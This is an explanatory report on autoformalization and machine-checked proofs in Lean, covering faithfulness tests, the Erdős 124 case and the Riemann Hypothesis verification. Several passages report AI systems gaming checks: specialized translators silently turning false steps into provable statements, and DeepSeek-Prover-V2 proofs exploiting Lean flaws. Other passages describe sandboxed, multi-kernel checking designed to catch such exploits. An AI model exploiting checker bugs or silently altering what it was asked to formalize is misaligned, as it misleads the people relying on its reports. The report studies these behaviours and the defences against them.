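Sometimes the missing definitions are of well-known concepts. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which claims that two invariants of an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025 Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither invariant, so anyone translating this one-line conjecture would first have had to define both.

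When Patel and colleagues added a few hundred tokens of the preceding textbook text to the prompt, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 16.7% to 15.2% on definitions and from 7.8% to 6.9% on statements. But they didn't test any frontier models as translators, and each model translated one entry at a time, without building up a library.

Long-running agents can do much better than that. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. Including the supporting lemmas, it formalized 258 results in all, none with a `sorry`. Anthropic's Fermat proof and Axiom's version of the Stacks Project also required many new definitions. These are selected successes, whereas MathAtlas samples from whole textbooks, so they don't show how often such a system would formalize an arbitrary page correctly.

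### What each test can and can't catch

Some tests of a statement have definite answers. This is how they work out for the three unfaithful versions above:

| Test | `b_unrestricted` | `zero_allowed` | `whole_numbers` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lean accept the statement? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it provable or refutable? | Refutable | Refutable | Provable |
| Do the hypotheses contradict each other? | No | No | Yes |
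| Is it logically equivalent to `correct`? | No | No | Yes |

Compilation catches none of these translation errors. When Xin, Guo and colleagues filtered their data, they checked for contradictory hypotheses, from which a prover can prove anything, but this check misses the other errors. A definition can't be proved or refuted, so these tests show even less about whether it is right.

The last "yes" in the table follows from ordinary logic, though it looks wrong. Any two true theorems imply each other, because a proof of one need not use the other. By this standard, 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A program that compares a translation with a trusted reference by proving each from the other must therefore allow only proofs that turn one statement into the other. BEq, a measure from 2025, does this by building on the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition.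 Under this restriction, a faithful translation may fail if it is phrased very differently from the reference.

A comparison of this kind can also mislead when the reference is wrong. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give an example from ProofNet in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. A linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, and one exercise concerns a vector space over F. ProofNet's Lean version covered only the complex numbers. The experts who produced a corrected edition, ProofNet-Verified, later fixed this. Comparison with the original version would have rejected a faithful translation and accepted one with the same mistake. Any theorem that cited the original would also have lacked the real case.

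Back-translation, in which a model translates the formal statement into English, needs no reference, and FMC's pipeline uses it as a filter. Comparing the translation with the original would probably catch `b_unrestricted`, since the translation would not require b to be positive. But `zero_allowed` might pass, because the translation loses Lean's convention for division and the reader again assumes that 1/a rules out zero. If the model also omits the words "whole numbers", `whole_numbers` passes as well.

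Model judges compare the formal and informal versions. Patel and colleagues tested several on 200 translations from their graduate textbooks that compiled and that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. CriticLean is a model trained for this job. Its 14-billion-parameter version was 84.4% accurate on its own benchmark, but CriticLean was only 56% accurate on the graduate statements, little better than guessing. The best judge, GPT-5.2, reached 80% on statements and 86% on definitions, but it had the advantage of a prompt with examples from the same textbooks.

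A formal statement can also be tested through its consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) has a model read the English statement and write probes, which are claims that should or shouldn't follow from it. To aim the probes at likely mistakes, a program first alters the statement, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and the model looks for facts that distinguish the altered version from the original. Lean then has up to 30 seconds to check whether the formal statement implies each probe. For the claim about reciprocals, a good probe is −1/2 ≥ 4, the case a = 2 and b = −1, which follows from `b_unrestricted` but not from `correct`.

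This test is also limited because true theorems imply each other. Since `whole_numbers` is true, it implies no false probe, and a prover can derive any true probe without using it. The time limit helps a little, because the prover may not be able to prove a hard probe in time without the statement. The probes must also be translated into Lean, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the statement and the probes.

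Mohammad and Sheikh report that their method caught 89.6% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. A model judge caught 63.3%, and type-checking caught 41.2%. The type-checking result is puzzling because they define these errors as ones that leave the statement well typed, so type-checking should have caught almost none. They tested their own method on their own benchmark in a workshop paper, so the numbers need independent confirmation.

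### Translators that correct the mathematics

Most of these tests assume that the English statement is true. A translator used to check a model's reasoning will also be given false statements, and it should translate those into false Lean statements. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight systems do this.

One study used 12,784 checkable reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. The solutions came from four datasets that range from school word problems to olympiad questions. A language model altered each step to make it false. For instance, "a > b and b > c, so a > c" could become "a > b and b > c, so c > a". Each autoformalization system translated both versions, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove and to refute every translation.

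A provable translation of a false step is a silent correction, while a refutable translation of a valid step is an error that the translator introduced. Cornish and colleagues combine them into a lower limit on how often a system is unfaithful:

½ · (share of valid steps refuted) + ½ · (share of false steps proved) + (share of translations that failed)

The halves appear because half of the test steps are valid and half are false. The result is only a lower limit because the prover misses some proofs and an unfaithful translation can have the same truth value as the original step. For example, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

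All four specialized translators, Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, often corrected false steps. In an altered problem involving the equation 3ˣ = 5, Kimina made x a natural number, although it had correctly made x a real number in the unaltered problem. The equation then had no solution, so the false conclusion followed from a contradiction, as in `whole_numbers`. Goedel, the best of the four at translating valid steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the three harder datasets.

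The general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) made fewer silent corrections. Claude and Gemini had a lower total than Goedel on every dataset. Cornish and colleagues suspect that specialized training is responsible, because it uses statements paired with successful proofs and may teach translators to produce provable statements whatever the input. If so, the common practice of cleaning training data by keeping only translations that a prover can prove would make the problem worse.

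The altered steps seem reliable enough to support this conclusion. Three models judged 97.8% of them false on average, and people agreed with one of those models, GPT-5.2, on 95.9% of a sample of 219. When a simple program made the changes, the four specialized translators ranked in the same order on every dataset. Goedel's share of provable false steps rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets, though some of the program's changes left the step true, as when it changed "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

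Silent correction can help when the goal is to produce a valid proof. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Codex repaired some of Minerva's faulty drafts, which led to valid proofs. When the goal is to find mistakes in an argument, however, silent correction hides them.

### Locating the mistake

A verdict on a whole statement doesn't show which part needs fixing. Feng and colleagues built FaithAlign, a benchmark in which a model must link each phrase of the English to the Lean code that expresses it and label each link faithful or unfaithful. In `correct`, "positive" corresponds to `ha` and `hb`, and "add up to 1" to `h`. In `b_unrestricted`, the requirement that b be positive has no counterpart, which is a defect.

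The benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links, and a quarter of the links involve the surrounding text or an unstated assumption. Four graduate-level experts spent about eight person-months annotating it. A second annotator revised each item, and the final links overlapped 81.9% with the first versions, so experts don't always mark up a statement the same way.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. This score combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and gives partial credit for an imprecise location. Astra found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with more than one defect. Yet Feng and colleagues found that its accuracy in classifying items as faithful or unfaithful was 93.1%, averaged over the two classes.

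Both results can be true because a model needs to find only one defect to reject a statement. In items with two defects, Astra found exactly one 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each defect independently. It may tend to stop looking after the first. A strong model is therefore fairly good at deciding which translations to reject, at least when it has the relevant context, but someone who fixes only the errors it reports may leave others in place.

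Astra missed 68.6% of the defects that involved earlier text or library definitions, although Feng and colleagues had given it this material.

A companion test withheld the informal context, which left the meaning ambiguous in 85 of the 146 items. The correct answer for those items was that they could not be decided. Astra gave that answer for 28.2% of them and otherwise chose a reading and gave a definite verdict. When the context spelled out each reading, Astra judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases. A judge given a theorem without its context may therefore return a confident answer based on a guess.

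### The Erdős problem that was too easy

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124, which had been open for 30 years. The problem concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers of several fixed bases. Buzzard replied in the forum thread that someone first had to check whether the Lean statement matched what Erdős meant and whether the solution was already in the literature.

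Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, said that Aristotle's proof was correct and that it solved a problem Erdős had posed. But Erdős had posed two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to solve it. The easier one, which the proof does solve, is in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom thought the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously.

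According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this speculation.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* classes the case as a misformalization. Bloom's more detailed account attributes it instead to the English problem, which was already too easy before anyone translated it. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle on it, also regarded the Lean version as faithful to the website's wording, or slightly stronger. Comparing the Lean with the English would therefore have revealed little wrong. The problem came to light because the proof was suspiciously short.

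Other Erdős statements contained translation errors. The Lean version of problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and the one for problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. AI provers helped find such errors, because an unexpectedly easy proof can indicate that the formal statement is wrong. Some easy proofs are valid solutions, though. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced weeks later as the first full, autonomous resolution of an Erdős problem by AI.

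The wording also affects how many problems a prover can be said to have solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom examined nine Erdős statements that a proof-search agent had resolved, evidently the nine credited to AlphaProof Nexus. The statements come from seven problems, four of which the agent clearly solved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open. Of the remaining two problems, the agent settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

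Adamczewski and Bloom relied on expert review for their benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Fifty statements came from Formal Conjectures, and when a problem had several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An automated pipeline wrote the other 18, and he checked each against the original. Expert review works well when the curator of the problems is available, but few collections have such a person.

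*OpenFrontiers* used two AI reviewers for each of its 200 statements. One compared the Lean version with the source clause by clause, and the other looked for loopholes that would make the statement easy to prove or refute. After up to two rounds of repair, neither reviewer found a serious problem. The second reviewer could have caught a case like problem 124, because it looks for an easy proof even when the Lean and the English agree. But a stronger prover may still find a loophole that the reviewer missed.

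Choosing simple subject matter further reduces the risk of mistranslation. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so there are few library definitions to misuse. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the mathematical significance of these conjectures uncertain.

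## What does a computer-checked proof establish that a written proof does not?

A faithful statement is one of four things to look for when someone announces that Lean has checked a theorem. Kevin Buzzard set out the list on his blog, Xena, on 12 November 2026, mainly for people judging code that an AI had written:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
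4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

If all four answers are satisfactory, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, even if nobody has read the proof. Confidence in a written proof depends on how carefully people have read it. Eight days after Buzzard's post, a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians used his list to judge it.

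### Four ways to be misled

Buzzard gives a definition named `FermatsLastTheorem` as an example of a wrong statement. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c whenever n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, although nobody could prove the statement.

An expert can spot that mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing its statement imports over 250,000 lines from the Tau Ceti library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that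 the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false. But a successful proof wouldn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier, such as a definition of "simple" that is too narrow.

The Lean code may also prove less than the announcement claims. Paper 194 in OpenAI's October collection claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code proved more than this. Its press release of 26 October is more contentious, because it claimed a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists, and called this part of a Clay Millennium Prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that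 the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes properties of the resulting theory. If the critic is right, the press release could be wrong even if the Lean code has no errors.

Compiling is a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because compiling Lean can run arbitrary programs, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

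Code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's flexible syntax lets a file redefine the natural numbers or their arithmetic and then state a theorem that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, so reading the theorem on screen isn't enough. A proof can also depend on an extra axiom, or on code that adds a theorem without having the kernel check it.

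### From an axiom list to independent kernels

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to fool the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, without assuming that the model intends to cheat.

Simple checks are enough when no one is trying to pass off a false proof. Marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted a theorem, but they appear even when an earlier lemma contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Running `#print axioms` on the theorem reveals the `sorry`. The tool lean4checker then replays the stored proofs through the kernel, in case some code bypassed it.

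None of this protects against a file that compromises the computer while Lean compiles it. Comparator, the tool that the manual calls its gold standard, works in four steps:

1. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate "challenge" file, using only trusted definitions.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox.
3. It exports the proof as plain data, which can't run anything.
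4. Outside the sandbox, it has a kernel recheck the exported proof, and compares the statement proved with the one in the challenge file.

The challenge file must still be correct. According to the Lean Language Reference, users must also trust the sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel and Lean's logic.

Checking a proof with several kernels guards against a mistake in any one of them. Lean's kernel and the checkers of other proof assistants have had bugs. If programmers write several checkers separately, in different languages, the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that few serious bugs turned up for many years, until AI models became good at finding them. The Lean Kernel Arena website now lists 36 checkers.

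Separate checkers could still share a flaw if Lean's logic had one, so Breitner wanted a checker that had been proved correct. He first tried to make a checker that justified every step in set theory as it ran, but the bookkeeping made it too slow. His later program, con-leche, instead has a single mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do.

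Breitner says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. The faulty DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs don't contradict this, because training can favour such proofs without the model planning to exploit a bug.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to the expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the conjecture, along with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The claimed proof consisted of Lean code in 175,187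 files, with no conventional paper.

Alpöge didn't write the statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib already contained it:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because zeta is infinite there and Lean has to give it some value. The definition of `riemannZeta` matters as much as these lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this part of Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to prove from faulty definitions.

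Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of the announcement and reported his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also compared his copy of Mathlib with the official one byte by byte, so the proof couldn't have relied on an altered library. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which goes through Buzzard's four questions.

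| Question | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Right statement? | It is Mathlib's own, vetted by experts in Lean and number theory | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Does it compile? | All 175,187 files, with no errors | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others |
| Does it prove that statement? | Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode both found an exact match | Lean and Mathlib communities |
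| Is the proof valid? | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel and several other checkers accept it | Sutherland, Rubinstein, Lean and Mathlib communities |

Compiling the proof took much longer than rechecking it. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, checked the full exported proof in under 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. In Rubinstein's run, it checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on.

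Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic made both the proof and the agent that helped test it. This would be a serious weakness if the evidence were a model's opinion, but the kernels are ordinary programs. Rubinstein published his scripts, and dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file, so a model that misreported one run couldn't have changed the others.

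A second check came from a rewrite. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Comparator accepted it after five hours with six kernels, two of them versions of Lean's own. Rubinstein had to run comparator without its sandbox because his cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland got the same verdict with the sandbox on. The rewrite follows the original argument, so it isn't a separate proof, but it makes an accident somewhere in the original 17 million lines less plausible.

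The joint statement vouches by name only for the Riemann Hypothesis. The generalized version has passed the same machine checks, and Rubinstein explains why its Lean statement is correct, but that statement's wording has had less public scrutiny. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded its million-dollar prize. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the prize requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December 2026, there was little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but no complete written proof existed.

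### A paper and its Lean code can differ

OpenAI announced that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Whether this can happen is another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI released a written proof in a 166-page paper and a computer-checked proof in Lean. The formalization took 17 hours, and OpenAI described the Lean code as formalizing the results in the paper. That description could lead readers to conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

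*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with a small example of a valid Lean proof that doesn't verify the written argument it was meant to formalize. A user claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the user's argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors instead, so Lean accepted the proof even though the user's argument was wrong.

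Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a square with opposite edges joined, whose average is zero. An operator N measures how fast a function changes in the fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). Undoing N means finding the function N⁻¹F, again with average zero, whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F by the size of F. If ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, the two versions are

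paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where the constants Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean code uses m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and |k| measures how rapidly the wave oscillates.

- If F has s bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻ˢ.
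- Undoing N divides that wave by a multiple of v · k. This number can be close to zero, but the division enlarges the wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
- Taking m derivatives enlarges it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.

Each wave therefore contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(m + 1 − s). With s = m + 4, as in the paper, the exponent is −3. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. With s = m + 3, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which grows without limit, so this argument needs at least four extra derivatives.

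The Lean proof reserves m + 1 derivatives for the last two steps, then applies a general lemma that uses four more to make the sum finite, although three would have been enough. The resulting estimate is weaker because it uses m + 5 derivatives instead of m + 4. For F = cos(20πy₁), where y₁ is the first coordinate, each derivative multiplies the function's size by 20π, or about 63, so the Lean bound is about 63 times looser than the paper's, ignoring constants.

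The Lean theorem is still valid, since the kernel accepted everything built on the weaker bound. The steps above also prove the paper's estimate. But the Lean code does not check that estimate, and it would have compiled even if the paper had contained a mistake at this point.

In a more substantial case, the paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure in terms of one other quantity, while the Lean version's bound also depends on a second quantity and has a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

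### Does undecidability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such mismatches. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translator has to do, is harder than the halting problem.

The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm always answers correctly, but one can reach the right answer in the limit by running the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, although an observer may never know whether it has settled. The Solvability Complexity Index is the number of such limits, nested one inside another, that a problem needs. The halting problem has index 1. Bastounis and colleagues give the resolution of ambiguity an index of infinity, meaning that no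 finite number of limits is enough.

Resolving an ambiguity in a paper can require hard mathematics. Suppose a paper says that the curves in some family have a bounded number of rational points. This could mean that one bound holds for every curve, or that each curve has its own bound. A reader who tries to settle the meaning by assuming the paper is correct would have to know which version is true, and that may be an open problem.

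If the argument is sound, no program can translate every possible text faithfully, but the argument doesn't establish how often a program fails on the texts people actually write. Similarly, no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, yet provers now settle many of them. A human referee faces the same ambiguities as a program, and either can ask the author what was meant. With the Erdős problems, for example, Thomas Bloom could explain which version was intended.

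The theorem also doesn't explain the example that Bastounis and colleagues work out in most detail. The expression m + 4 is not ambiguous. The Lean code differs because the task was to produce a proof that compiles, and a looser estimate was enough. Mismatches like this can be found. When asked specifically about Lemma 8.6, GPT-6 Astra located the discrepancy in under four minutes and traced it to the right lemma. Searching 166 pages without such a hint takes more effort, but undecidability doesn't rule it out.

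### Are written proofs good enough?

At the 2025 olympiad, language models that wrote English proofs reached gold-medal scores, and the systems that wrote Lean did no better. Prose also has an advantage when Mathlib lacks the needed definitions. A geometer can state the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, in a sentence, but a Lean statement takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Mathematicians want more from a paper than a correct proof, and First Proof, the evaluation on research problems, grades more than correctness, which is all a kernel can check.

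OpenAI's October collection of 722 papers shows the weakness of relying on written proofs. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. That is a small share of the roughly 400 papers without Lean, but it counts only the errors found so far, and experts are unlikely to have read all the rest closely. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. However, Lean code rules out such errors only in the parts of a paper it covers, and in the paper on Lech's conjecture it does not cover the main theorem.

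The olympiad comparison doesn't carry over to long proofs. Markers can read a solution of a few pages, but Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that the twelve referees of Hales's Kepler proof were only 99% certain after four years. The Riemann proof is far longer, and its checkers took a day. If Alpöge had released only a written proof, a careful mathematician would have had good reason to ignore it, because wrong proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year.

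Formal checking is also no longer confined to large companies. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes verifying his own papers with AI and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model. Authors who check their own papers know what the theorem ought to say, so for them the first of Buzzard's questions is the easy one.

A proof checked in Lean is much stronger evidence that a theorem is true than a written proof is. But readers still have to judge whether a particular written argument is sound and whether it is any good, because the Lean proof can take a different route.

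### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians want a proof to show why a theorem is true, and the largest AI proofs so far do this badly, whether written or computer-checked. OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript runs to 1,147 pages. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a second post by the critic of that release, calls it "slop" and criticizes the physicists who received the material from OpenAI for keeping it secret for a month. It adds that their published assessments mostly check whether the Lean code matches the prose claims. This checking is useful, but it doesn't explain the physics.

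The Riemann proof is a stranger case because its own discoverer doesn't fully understand it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In his note he names some ingredients, such as a long chain of theta lifts, which carry information between different families of functions. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude proposed how long the chain should be. DeMillo and Lipton's objection, that a theorem joins mathematics when people read, criticise and generalise it, applies here with some force because that process has hardly begun.

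One reply is that a checked proof makes it easier to gain understanding afterwards. A reader who is stuck on a step doesn't have to wonder whether it is wrong, as they would with an unchecked proof, and can concentrate on understanding it. This works only if the reader follows the Lean argument itself, because a prose summary written by a model can contain new mistakes.

Another reply is that the size of a first proof is a poor guide to the size of the last. The Riemann code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Sernau and his colleagues also made a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, intended to be readable. The critic notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code.

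Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof best shows how far this has progressed. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two estimates, which it proves for suitable primes using published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers who want to know why those hypotheses hold still have to read the Lean code.

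## What does AI do for the people who build and maintain formal libraries?

A Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be valid even if nobody had read all the code. Mathlib's code must also be valid, but because people keep building on it, they must be able to read it, apply it to new problems and update it. AI tools now help with this work, on everything from single lines in an editor to projects with thousands of lemmas.

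### A session at the editor

Suppose a mathematician is proving `even_plus_even` in an editor that shows the proof state beside the code. She has reached the goal `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` and can't remember Lean's name for the distributive law.

Lean Copilot, a plug-in from 2024, runs a language model inside Lean. Its command `suggest_tactics` lists possible next steps, and Lean tries each one so the user can see which would close the goal. `select_premises` lists library facts that may help, and `search_proof` looks for a complete proof.

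Lean Copilot's developers tested it by replaying textbook proofs and counting the tactics a user would still have had to type. The average was 2.08 per theorem with Lean Copilot and 3.86 with Lean's search tactic Aesop. These counts don't measure how much time the tool saves, since users also have to read its suggestions.

Others ask a chatbot. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who works on large Lean projects, wrote on the Lean community's forum in January 2026 that he used Claude almost as much as Mathlib's documentation to find theorem names and check syntax. He pasted parts of its answers into his editor by hand and asked whether the resulting code was still his.

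A user can write `sorry` in place of a proof and leave a coding agent to fill it in. LAMP, Srinivasan and Patawar's agent for combinatorics on words, first reads the library files that the theorem imports, so the model has the real lemma names and is less likely to invent them. One agent plans the proof and names the lemmas to use, and another writes the tactics with search tools like Ax-Prover's. The program replaces only the `sorry`, so a bad edit can't damage neighbouring theorems. If Lean rejects the proof, the error goes back to the agent that wrote the tactics, or to the planner if the approach seems wrong. On the developers' own test, removing the tools lowered the score by about 12 percentage points, and so did merging the two agents.

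When Claude Code was new, a researcher at the software-verification company Galois found that it could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*).

### How a blueprint divides the work

Much of the work of managing a large formalization goes into the blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose. It splits the proof into definitions and lemmas, records which ones each lemma uses, and links each to its Lean version. Contributors look for a lemma that has a Lean statement but no proof. They can prove it even if the lemmas it relies on are unproved, because Lean lets them cite a statement whose proof is still the placeholder `sorry`. Many people can therefore work at once.

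Writing a blueprint takes mathematical judgement. For the human-led Fermat project that Kevin Buzzard started in 2024, Richard Taylor worked out a route using Buzzard's advice on what would be easy or hard in Lean. Imperial College London's *A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* compares the task to teaching the computer a graduate course, since Mathlib already covers most of an undergraduate degree. The blueprint for the first phase alone has 86 pages. In his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026), Buzzard says he has spent this year writing out a detailed proof that a precise list of theorems known in the 1980s implies Fermat's Last Theorem.

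Blueprints also need more human review than proofs do, according to an administrator of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project in a post that Elektrine reproduces. When somebody replaces a `sorry` with a proof, automatic checks can do most of the reviewing, but no such check exists for the blueprint's prose. A mistake in the prose can waste the work of everyone who relies on the faulty lemma.

### How much of each project the AI did

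Language models had little part in formalizing the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, which concerns sets that grow only a little when their elements are added together. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians who proved the theorem, led the formalization, which took about three weeks in late 2023. People wrote the blueprint and nearly all the Lean.

Tao's Equational Theories Project, begun in September 2024, aimed to determine which of 4,694 simple laws about an operation that combines two things into one imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. The answer is "no" if there is an operation table that satisfies the first law but not the second. For example, the operation x ◇ y = 1 − xy on 0 and 1 is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so commutativity does not imply associativity. Conventional automatic provers and searches for such tables settled most of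 the questions in bulk, and people concentrated on the hard ones that remained.

Math Inc.'s agent Gauss wrote a much larger share of the proofs in its projects. In January 2024, Kontorovich and Tao started formalizing a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number. Math Inc. announced in September 2025 that Gauss had finished the formalization in three weeks, with a human-written plan and expert guidance.

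Gauss then worked on Maryna Viazovska's theorems about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Mathematicians set out the blueprint and the main concepts, according to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes*. In the 8-dimensional case, Gauss filled the gaps in days, while the human team had expected to need months. Avigad and colleagues describe a later decision to throw away machine-written sphere-packing code, which shows that the library work may remain to be done after a proof is finished.

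| Project | Plan and statements | Proofs | Reported time |
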